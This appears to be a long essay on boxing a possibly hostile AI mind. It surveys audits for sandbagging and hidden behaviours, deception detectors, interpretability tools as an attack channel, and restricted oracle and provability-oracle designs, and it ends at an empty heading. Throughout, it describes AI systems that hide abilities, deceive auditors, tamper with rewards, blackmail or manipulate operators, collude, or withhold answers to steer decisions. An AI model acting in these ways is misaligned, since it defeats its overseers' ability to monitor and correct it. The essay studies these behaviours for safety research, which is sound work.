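An audit is a slower method, in which people or AI agents investigate a model and report what they find. In a blind audit in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. That detection rate is encouraging, but the test included no innocent models, so we can't estimate the false-alarm rate that a Bayes calculation needs.

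*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish innocent models from ones that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. If those rates were typical, an accusation would be evidence of innocence, but five models are far too few to establish a rate. The auditors also used a deception probe, which correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but double negatives triggered it too.

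In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Sandbagging proved easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct worked example was enough to make the sandbaggers perform at full strength, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right.

*AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and extra training not to confess to it. One, for example, subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access named the hidden behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58% and beat every tool that read activations. On the models whose training made them hardest to audit, the average across tools was only 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues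 also found that investigators often had good evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. A one-bit instrument makes this problem worse, because somebody must think of the explanation before building the instrument. A program can't measure hostility until the operators have specified what hostility would look like.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *Introspection Adapters*, small sets of extra weights trained across hundreds of models with known quirks, to get a model to report its own hidden quirk when asked. With an adapter, the investigator's success rate on *AuditBench* was 59%. On the two sandbaggers that had defeated Taylor's auditors, 33.0% of responses mentioned something like sandbagging, against 15.8% for models without that fault. One response is therefore weak evidence. If the operators had put the chance of sandbagging at 10%, a response that mentioned it would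 raise their estimate to 19%, and one that didn't would lower it to 8%.

A box can do better by collecting responses before it sends anything out. A small program inside could gather 100 responses and send a 1 if at least 25 of them mention sandbagging. If every sandbagger produced such responses 33% of the time and every other model 15.8%, independently, the program would catch about 96% of sandbaggers with about 1% false alarms, roughly matching the instrument in the worked example. Those results depend heavily on the assumed rates. An innocent model that accused itself in 30% of its responses would be flagged nearly every time, and two sandbaggers are too few to justify assuming that the rest would behave alike.

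Some of the newest instruments produce text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activations into ordinary language. It also describes a test of the tool on a model with a planted motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports a success rate of 12 to 15% on that test, four to five times that of the methods it was compared with. Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) improved the method in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, partly by reducing the false claims in its explanations. They also found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

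### From planted minds to an unknown one

Bayes's rule requires the detection rate for hostile minds like the one in the box, which nobody has measured. Researchers have instead measured how often their instruments catch known lies, or models that the researchers themselves made deceptive.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack even trustworthy examples of deception to test detectors on. A model that gives false answers whenever the user is called Alice may be acting on reflex, without intending to deceive, much as an opossum plays dead without reasoning about what the predator will think. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. A detector could therefore do well on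 these cases and still miss a mind that lies as part of a plan, or do badly on them and still catch one.

Better verification solves only part of this problem. To show that a planted liar believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must detect the belief, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out this circularity. Researchers can use only lies that are detectable in some setting, but the hostile mind that operators should fear most may be one whose lies are not. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. The *AuditBench* models got theirs from narrow extra training, which changes a small and readable part of a model, so they may be easier to audit than a model whose aims developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise treats it as unclear whether success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones. In other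 cases, planted behaviours may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models specifically to fool auditors, and they note that faults arising by accident may be easier to detect.

A mind far cleverer than its examiners might also distort the internal state that the instrument reads.

The operators can include their doubt in the calculation. Suppose they are 80% confident that the 95% detection rate carries over to this mind. If it doesn't, they assume the instrument is worthless and would flag a hostile mind only 1% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Their effective detection rate is then about 76%, and a clean reading leaves a 2.6% chance of hostility, more than four times the figure in the worked example. Improving the laboratory result from 95% to 100% would lower this only to 2.2%. Past a certain point, higher scores on planted models add very little, and the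 operators would gain more from reasons to believe that the scores apply to this mind.

### The instrument as a channel

*Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel*, a post from August 2022, argues that the instrument can't be the passive observer we have assumed so far. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and its tools are programs that take the mind's internal state as input. A mind that can shape its own state can exploit a flaw in such a tool to take control of the machine that runs the tool. As a precedent, the post mentions that people have made DNA that infects a laboratory's computer when the laboratory sequences it. The post argues that interpretability tools will be too complex for anyone to prove free of flaws, that a superintelligence will therefore always be able to subvert them, and that developers must make an AI safe before it becomes that capable.

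One commenter replied that engineers can make a narrow, well-defined interface with no security holes, because the interface is much simpler than the AI or its training environment. The commenter added that an automatic rule, such as cutting the power when the tool detects a particular plan, gives the mind no way out unless somebody designs the rule badly. The post's author agreed that this arrangement was "pretty secure", but thought it wouldn't help, since a superintelligence would break the tool and keep the power on.

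Both may be right, since the commenter was defending the box and the author was attacking the evidence. In a sealed probe, a subverted tool can still send only one bit, so the 2ⁿ bound holds if the rest of the box does. The bound gives less protection when the tool writes explanations for people to read. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* lists three conditions under which such a channel hurts the people using it: it yields little information for its bandwidth, the AI is very capable, and the box has weak security. The operators may need only one bit from an explanation, so they could keep the text inside the box and have a fixed program reduce it to "hostile" or "clean", which would stop the mind from using the text to persuade them.

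That program would still depend on the tool. A mind that has taken over the tool chooses the reading, so the operators are in effect asking the mind whether it is safe. A clean reading therefore leaves the chance of hostility at 10%.

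## Oracles that may choose only from a short list of answers

A mind that doesn't care about helping its operators might still tell them the truth if it were rewarded for doing so. But wanting reward also gives it a reason to escape, because outside the box it could take control of whatever gives out the reward. Several oracle designs try to reward accuracy while leaving the mind either nothing to gain from escape or no way to escape.

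*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) surveys methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable problems even with this restricted kind of AI. In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which limits each answer to about 1.6 bits. Letting the oracle state a probability to three figures would raise this to about ten bits, although the operators might then need fewer follow-up questions. Armstrong warns that even an oracle with three answers could gradually push human development in a direction of its choosing.

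### Taking the escape off the list

In the model of Armstrong and O'Rourke, the operators exclude *e*, the output that leads to the oracle's release, from L, the list of permitted answers. The oracle would still prefer *e*, because escape earns it the highest possible reward, but it can't send it, so its choice depends on the reward for each answer on L.

Suppose L contains five companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. One possible reward is

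R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of permitted answers and r(o) is the rank of the named company at the end of the week. Naming the best company earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1, naming the second best earns 0.75, and naming the worst earns 0. In the extreme case of a list with only "yes" and "no", the formula gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

The operators can also ask questions whose answers nobody can look up afterwards, such as which of many research projects to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle names along with another chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice is judged to turn out, which they allow to be entirely subjective. The oracle then has a reason to pick the project that will most impress the judges, which may not be the most valuable one.

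### How short is short enough

For answers longer than a yes or no, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting only shorter messages. If K were 20 bits, the list of permitted messages, L, would contain all 1,048,575 strings of up to 19 bits, including the empty string. The oracle would have almost 20 bits of choice, because it could vary a message's length as well as its contents.

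Nobody knows K, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Researchers could show volunteers thousands of short messages and find no harm, but they would learn little about a message that a superintelligence had chosen for particular readers on a particular day. K also depends on the question and the response plan. K is a single bit if a 1 means release, but even a long answer may be harmless if the operators are naming a ship. The 2ⁿ bound doesn't require an estimate of K, because it starts from the risk in the response plan.

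Operators who are unsure of K may have to make L much smaller than they would like. They will then be tempted to get a long answer by asking for several short ones.

### Safe answers that combine into a dangerous one

To make the short list harder to exploit, the reward must be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that cared about its total reward for the year might give a bad answer today if that led the operators to ask easier questions tomorrow. It could also spread a dangerous message across several permitted answers, then collect the reward for escaping.

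Using a separate oracle for each part doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider operators who are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has only 32 possible answers, but the operators read the two halves together as one of 1,024 messages, and nobody has shown that all of those are safe. If one of those messages would free both oracles, each gains more by sending its half of that message than by sending its half of the right answer. They might manage this without communicating, since two copies of the same program could independently work out the same message.

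The remedy is for the operators to run one oracle, check its 5 bits, reward it and shut it down before they run the other. The first oracle earns its reward by being right and gains nothing from what happens later. The second can complete a dangerous message only if the correct first half happens to be the start of one.

Suppose the 1,024 possible answers are squares on a map with 32 rows and 32 columns, and the operators want to know where to dig for ore. A survey might confirm the row before they ask for the column. Some questions can't be divided in this way. If the answer is a 10-bit code for a lock that gives no response until the whole code is right, the operators can't verify half of it before asking for the rest.

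*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes testing a random sample of the oracle's answers to questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. The operators must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. If a thousand sampled answers are all correct, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its answers are false. This test would probably catch an oracle that is often wrong, but it could easily miss a rare lie. If the oracle lies once in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of missing the lie.

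The same paper suggests putting a question to several different oracles that can't communicate, because a lie would succeed only if they all told the same one. With 1,024 possible answers, two oracles that picked wrong answers at random would agree only once in 1,023 times. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two oracles that both lie will always agree. Shortening the list therefore makes this check less useful, even though it makes the answers safer to read.

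### Answers that make themselves true

An accurate answer can do harm if it changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose the operators ask whether a bank will fail this month and plan to publish the answer. The oracle scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without an answer, the bank has a 5% chance of failing. A published "no" would reassure depositors and reduce this to 3%, so "no" would score 0.97 on average. If a published "yes" would start a panic that ruined the bank 90% of the time, "yes" would score 0.9, and the oracle would answer "no". But if the panic would ruin the bank 99% of the time, "yes" would score 0.99. The oracle would then answer "yes" and almost certainly destroy the bank, not out of hostility but to raise its average score by 0.02.

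Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would be best when the oracle stays silent is still the best when people hear it:

arg max 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = arg max 𝔼[R(o′)]

Here 𝔼 means the expected value, ∅ is a blank answer, and arg max picks the answer o′ on L with the highest expected reward. The bank question meets the condition if a "yes" ruins the bank 90% of the time, but not if it does so 99% of the time. To know which case applies, the operators have to predict how the public will react to an answer the Oracle hasn't given yet. They can avoid this by asking about things that nobody's reaction can change, such as whether a given number is prime.

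### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The operators ask about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes down an answer, *o*. With some small probability, an erasure follows, which means nobody ever sees *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits until F is known, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and only then read *o*.

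The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o)

where E is the event of an erasure, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who reports their true expectation. A common example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 scores −25 on average and an answer of 10 scores −50.

The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects F to be in a world where nobody reads its answer. It can't gain by manipulating its readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads the answer. The probability of erasure scales the expected reward for every answer equally and doesn't change which answer is best, so erasures can be rare.

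Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the actual profit was 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that were erased unread. Its error went to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what the profits would be if nobody saw its predictions.

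By the same formula, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would predict 10.5 for that company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That prediction would be exactly right, but only because the oracle had made it. The counterfactual oracle's prediction of 6 is wrong about the published case, but the operators get a figure that the oracle did not cause.

For this to work, the operators must find out the answer themselves after an erasure. If they asked whether a medical treatment works, they must test it, or the automatic system will have nothing to score the oracle's answer against. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The automatic system must also resist manipulation, since it reads the oracle's output when people don't.

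A counterfactual oracle's answer can be any length. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, a report on a competition for good questions, the best ideas for this kind of oracle were to have it predict what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. The judge found the suggestions of Wei Dai, a contributor to online discussions of AI safety, the most useful of these. If the answer was erased unread, people would do the work and the automatic system would compare it with the prediction. One danger is that another AI might do some of that work. An accurate oracle would then reproduce whatever that AI wrote, including anything meant to manipulate its readers.

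### Boxed Myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic AI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with the human operator who reads its output. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It is myopic in that it maximises only the reward for the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends, any remaining steps earn 0, and then the door opens. The episode's rewards are fixed before the operator can act in the outside world, so the AI can't increase them by gaining power there. The argument requires a room that leaks no information, which is a separate problem.

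Another difficulty, Cohen and colleagues point out, is that the AI has to learn what determines its reward. It might conclude that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting, after leaving, some process that alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's observations fit both theories.

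Their solution is to bias the AI against theories that need a lot of memory to predict the events of an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate theory needs more memory if it tracks the outside world during the episode as well as the room. Given that assumption, they prove that a strong enough bias makes it arbitrarily likely that the AI will eventually settle on theories in which the outside world can't affect its current rewards. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the 2021 version of the work, describes this as the AI learning a true fact about its situation. In ten simulated control tasks, they found that successful neural networks tended to be larger for larger environments. They present this as early evidence for the assumption and don't claim that it settles the matter.

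Cohen and colleagues also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults less and less often. But nobody could run this AI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many rival versions of the world. The safety proof also covers only the AI's eventual behaviour. Cohen and colleagues expect the AI to learn that its reward stops once the door opens, and to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there, but they offer only an informal argument for this.

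In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's post about the design, Dai gave an example of how the door rule could corrupt even a one-bit answer. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. Even if they do, the AI will say no, because a "yes" would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. Cohen replied that operators can only set tasks they can judge without leaving, so here they are really asking for an answer that sounds plausible.

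The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected more generally that the system gives answers that look good to a person but may not be good, and that people who relied on it would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen suggested asking for a proposal in one episode and for its flaws in the next, so that operators gradually become better judges. Dai answered that the AI would also choose the criticism for how convincing it sounded, so the operators would need a criticism of the criticism, and so on through an exponentially growing tree of arguments.

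Dai also worried that the AI's surest way to get a high reward might be to hypnotize the operator, or to persuade them of a world view in which the AI deserves full marks. Dai put the chance that something like this would be the AI's best strategy at over 90%, if the episodes and answers were long enough. The operator might then leave the room and spread the new ideas. Cohen accepted that the design doesn't protect the operator, but thought a catastrophe unlikely because the AI would have no reason to aim for one. This is a good answer for disasters that take skill and planning, but a weaker one for persuasive ideas, which can spread without anyone planning it. Dai suggested limiting the number and length of the answers, which would turn the AI back into a low-bandwidth oracle.

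Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail more serious than deception. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They argue that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

### A mind that wants something other than reward

All these designs rely, at least for truthful answers, on the mind caring only about the reward its operators give it, which is in doubt when the mind is possibly hostile. Rewarding a system for accuracy may produce one that wants the reward, or one that wants something else and has learned that accurate answers keep it in use. In the bank example, an oracle that wanted a financial crisis would say yes even if this halved its expected reward. A counterfactual oracle with such aims would write to influence its human readers, and would lose only its score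 on the rare occasions when an erasure occurs.

The problem can arise even for an AI fully defined in mathematics. Boxed Myopic AI maximises reward by definition, but it uses whichever theory of the world best fits its observations and its built-in biases. Dai and Christiano raised the possibility that this theory might contain simulated aliens with their own aims, who predict accurately to gain influence over the AI. Cohen awarded Dai's comment on this $120, the largest prize in the discussion. In a related exchange, Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such theories would dominate a proposed version of the AI, and conceded that this was very high. The published version weighs theories differently.

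The best reply to the objection is that a short list limits the mind whatever it wants. A hostile mind can't send *e* if *e* is not on L, and the 2ⁿ bound holds even for the worst possible motives. The counterfactual oracle and Boxed Myopic AI lack this protection because they let people read long messages and rely on the mind having no reason to misuse them. But the operators can combine the methods. A counterfactual oracle limited to yes or no has a reason to be truthful if it wants reward, and only one bit to misuse if it doesn't. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* similarly recommends supplementing the physical box with controls on an oracle's motives, on the grounds that imperfect precautions are still useful.

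If the mind is hostile, the operators still have no reason to believe its yes or no. It may have answered every earlier question truthfully so that they would trust it on this one.

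## Letting a proof checker produce the bit

Operators can trust a proof without trusting its author, because a verifier can check it. Yudkowsky based a design on this idea and called it a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. The name refers to the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all their results.

### The concessions behind the design

Yudkowsky reached this design through an imaginary argument between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could do harm. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that the currents in its transistors also give off radio waves. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but Bob says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers.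 Even if she doesn't tell it about people, he says, it may deduce a lot from its own code. So she limits its answers to a few bits and releases them at a fixed time.

Bob asks what anyone could learn from a few bits. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger. Bob says she couldn't trust the answer, because the AI might be steering the world towards a future AI with which it has a tacit bargain. Alice finally gives up on asking for its opinions. She proposes that the AI submit only proofs of theorems fixed in advance, to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 and is then burned with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless.

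### What a 0 and a 1 mean

Since a sound verifier reports a 1 only when given a valid proof, the mind can only supply a proof or withhold it. A 1 settles the question, but a 0 has several possible explanations. The statement may be false, or it may be neither provable nor refutable from the axioms. The shortest proof may be too long for the mind to find, or the mind may have found a proof and withheld it. Suppose the operators think there is a 50% chance that a proof exists, and that a cooperative mind would find an existing proof 80% of the time. A 0 would lower the chance that a proof exists to about 17% if the mind is cooperative, but leave it at 50% if the mind always refuses.

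The operators can learn more by also accepting a proof of the statement's negation. The verifier then reports "proved", "refuted" or "neither". As long as the axioms are consistent, the mind can choose only between "neither" and whichever of the other two reports is correct.

### Certificates

A simple program can check answers to many questions besides whether a theorem has a proof. Suppose the operators want to know whether a lorry can visit 60 customers in under 500 kilometres. Finding such a route may be very hard, but anyone who has one can add up the distances. Such questions belong to a class called NP. When the answer to a question in NP is yes, there is a certificate, in this case the route, that a program can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

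A proposal from August 2022 extends the provability oracle to all of NP, with certificates in place of proofs. The operators could ask whether any chip design meets a written specification, or whether a program has a particular kind of security hole.

A "no" answer is harder to confirm. A route of 510 kilometres doesn't show that there is no shorter one, and in general nobody knows of a short certificate that would. If the mind submits nothing, there may be no qualifying route, or the mind may be hiding one.

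### Interactive proofs

The 2022 proposal avoids this problem by letting the verifier question the mind. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier that makes random choices in secret.

Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to her. The prover says one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether she did. If the colours differ, the prover always knows, but otherwise the prover has to guess and has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

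Mathematicians can question a prover about logic in a similar way. Take the condition "x or y", where x and y are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so its total over the four cases is the number of solutions, which is 3. Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4:

1. The verifier asks for the formula in x that remains after adding up the two cases of y. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two cases of x, a total of 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover must send a different formula, such as the constant 2.
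2. The verifier picks a random number, say 57, and sets x to it. The prover's formula gives 2, but the true value is 58. The prover must now defend another false claim, that 57 + y − 57y adds up to 2 over the two cases of y.
3. The verifier asks for this formula in y. The true one is 57 − 56y, so the prover must again send something else, such as the constant 1.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 900, and calculates 57 − 56 × 900 = −50,343. This isn't 1, so the prover has lied.

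Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks each number from a million possibilities, a lie survives with probability at most about two in a million. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases to add up, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. Longer conditions produce curves that can cross more often, so the verifier picks from a larger range. If the prover can defend a total of 0, the condition almost certainly has no solutions, so the verifier can confirm that the answer is no.

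The theorem IP = PSPACE identifies which questions this method can answer. IP is the class of questions for which a fast verifier can confirm a yes by exchanging a manageable number of messages with a prover. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Manageable" again means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) The theorem shows that the two classes are the same. This class includes questions about perfect play in generalised versions of many board games. It also includes the opposite of each of its questions, so the verifier can confirm a no as well as a yes.

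The theorem doesn't mean that the mind can solve all these problems. The 2022 proposal also leaves open how much extra work the prover must do to answer the verifier. The random choices must stay secret, because a prover that knew the next number could send a false formula that gave the right value at that number.

### Recovering a whole design

The operators may want the design itself, not just the news that one exists. Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, explained how they could recover it from yes-or-no answers. Suppose they want a control program for an irrigation system, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Unknown to them, the shortest programs that meet their specification are 0110, 1011 and 1100. They first ask whether any valid program has a length of one bit, then two, then three, and get a no each time. At four bits they get a yes, and they go on to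 ask about the beginning of the program:

| Question | Answer | Known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does any valid four-bit program begin with 0? | Yes | 0 |
| Does any begin with 00? | No | 01 |
| Does any begin with 010? | No | 011 |
| Is 0110 valid? | Yes | 0110 |

This takes eight questions, or two for each bit of the program. Christiano mentions a faster method that could recover a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions, but the last answer would have to be a full message, and the last question would have to allow only one solution.

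If the operators had asked for any valid program, the mind could have chosen among the three. A realistic specification might allow billions, and a hostile mind could pick one with a hidden weakness or a message in it. But only one of the shortest programs comes first in alphabetical order, so the operators learn all four of its bits without the mind having chosen any of them. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, an earlier post by Christiano, makes the same distinction between a problem with a unique solution and one where the mind can influence people by choosing among several.

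To remove this choice, the verifier must also confirm each "no". With certificates alone, the mind could withhold 0110 at the first question, and the operators would wrongly conclude that every valid program begins with 1. If it then withheld 1011, they would end up with 1100. With interactive proofs, the mind can only give the correct answer or stop responding.

Even then, the mind can choose when to stop cooperating. In a search with a million questions, this gives it about a million options, or 20 bits of choice. The operators can reduce this to one bit by having a fixed program inside the box conduct the whole search and release either the complete design or nothing. The mind would then have only two options, even if the design were a million bits long.

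The design can be dangerous even if the mind had no influence over it. Christiano's example is that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity, in which case the first one on the list probably would too.

### A mind that refuses to answer

The 2022 proposal calls strategic refusal a potentially fatal obstacle. Suppose the operators ask for a reactor design that meets ten safety conditions, and plan to drop some conditions if they get nothing. A mind that has a suitable design can withhold it to get the easier question. It gives only true answers, but it influences the operators by choosing which ones to give. If it can prove ten theorems on their list, it can produce any of 1,024 patterns of 0s and 1s by choosing which proofs to withhold.

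Christiano's 2010 scheme tried to deter minds from withholding proofs. The operators would use a new mind for each question, and each mind would care above all that the operators pressed its reward button before its punishment button. A mind that withheld a proof would therefore sacrifice what it cared about most. Yudkowsky objected that the minds could cooperate without any contact if each worked out what others in its position would do. Another reader replied that, if the minds had the preferences Christiano assumed, nothing the others could offer would make up for the punishment. The same reader thought real minds were very unlikely to have those preferences, since a real mind might expect a successor that escaped to undo its punishment.

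Dai later suggested that the minds might commit to cooperating before any of them knew whether it would find a proof. Christiano eventually added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the mind to answer, but it doesn't make a 1 less reliable, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the mind's reasons for submitting it.

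One of the two remedies the 2022 proposal suggests is to test different minds on problems of different difficulty, then replace or modify those that seem to be holding back. This works only as well as the operators can judge difficulty, because a failure to solve a problem looks the same whether the mind is unable or unwilling.

The other remedy is for the operators to decide in advance which questions they will ask after each possible answer. A refusal can then delay their work, but can't lead them to a question they haven't examined. According to the proposal itself, this may severely handicap operators who don't already have a plan that would work. The operators could also limit the mind to one bit by having the box output a 1 only if it has proofs of all ten theorems, but then a single unprovable theorem on the list would guarantee a 0.

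### Bugs in the verifier

In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader said that bug-free proof checkers already existed. Another asked how anyone could know that, and said that very good software has about one error per 10,000 lines.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and two proof checkers accepted it. One was the kernel of Lean, a programming language in which many mathematicians now write proofs. The kernel is the small central program that checks every step. The other was a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the proof exploited both. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the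 nanoda bug. Lean's developers produced a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of learning about it.

A mind that found such a bug could get a 1 for any statement, so the operators would have to trust the mind again. As with a subverted instrument, the 2ⁿ bound would still limit the harm unless the bug also let the mind open other channels. To reduce that risk, the operators can accept the proof only as data and never run any program the mind supplies. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a precaution, in which the checkers read an inert copy of the proof that malicious code in the original could not affect.

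The long-term remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker proved unable to accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so Lean also includes a version in another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

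Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under heavy human supervision, and Lean's older, official kernel checked the proof. Operators worried about a hostile author would therefore still be relying on an AI's work and on that kernel. Joachim Breitner, the human supervisor, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is reassuring about the AIs used so far, but a hostile mind in a box would have a much stronger motive to try.

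### Theorems that say something else

A perfect verifier can still give a misleading bit if the operators wrote down the wrong theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a version that says "natural numbers" is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). No mind could prove it, so the operators would get a 0 and might conclude that the mind couldn't prove Fermat's theorem.

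A statement that is too easy to prove would be worse, because the operators would get a 1 that meant very little. In the factory example, if "control" covered only what the AI owns, the AI could prove that it never controls more than half of the resources even while other agents did whatever it wanted.

Some theorems are hard to state formally even when mathematicians agree on what they mean. In Xena, Buzzard describes a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. He hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most irregular groups. The strongest evidence for the statement's correctness was that an AI system had proved it, since a mistake would probably have made it false. But a proof can't rule out a mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove.

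*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may produce a valid formal proof that doesn't follow the written argument. The paper says this happened with OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to rely on the written argument, but not to the operators of a provability oracle, who never see an argument. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) points out that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters.

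### The dispute over usefulness

Bob calls the finished device useless, and Alice replies that it could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead if the device had always existed. But he says MIRI's own research on AI would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of that work is thinking up theorems, not proving them. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. Bob objects that this would give the AI a rich output channel again, which it could use to slip something deadly into the design of future AIs.

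In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei generalize the objection. They say nobody has stated a plan that could save the world using only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. They add that humanity can't coordinate well enough to build only provability oracles, so more dangerous AIs would still arrive.

Christiano was more optimistic in 2010. He didn't think boxing was a good idea, but he strongly suspected that a device like his would make it "astronomically easier" to build a friendly AI. The 2022 proposal considers whether an oracle of this kind could enable pivotal acts, meaning actions by which the first careful team could prevent everyone else from causing an AI catastrophe. According to the proposal, the oracle could clearly find proofs, design software and break codes, but none of this would be enough. Designing molecular machines would be enough, but it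 was unclear whether anyone could specify them mathematically. The oracle might also help people find AI designs they could understand, which the proposal rates as possibly pivotal.

A commenter on *The Friendly AI Game* pointed out that a theorem prover that has no information about the world can't be used to determine what people value, or to translate a book into Finnish well enough to satisfy a native speaker.

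### The mathematics of 2026

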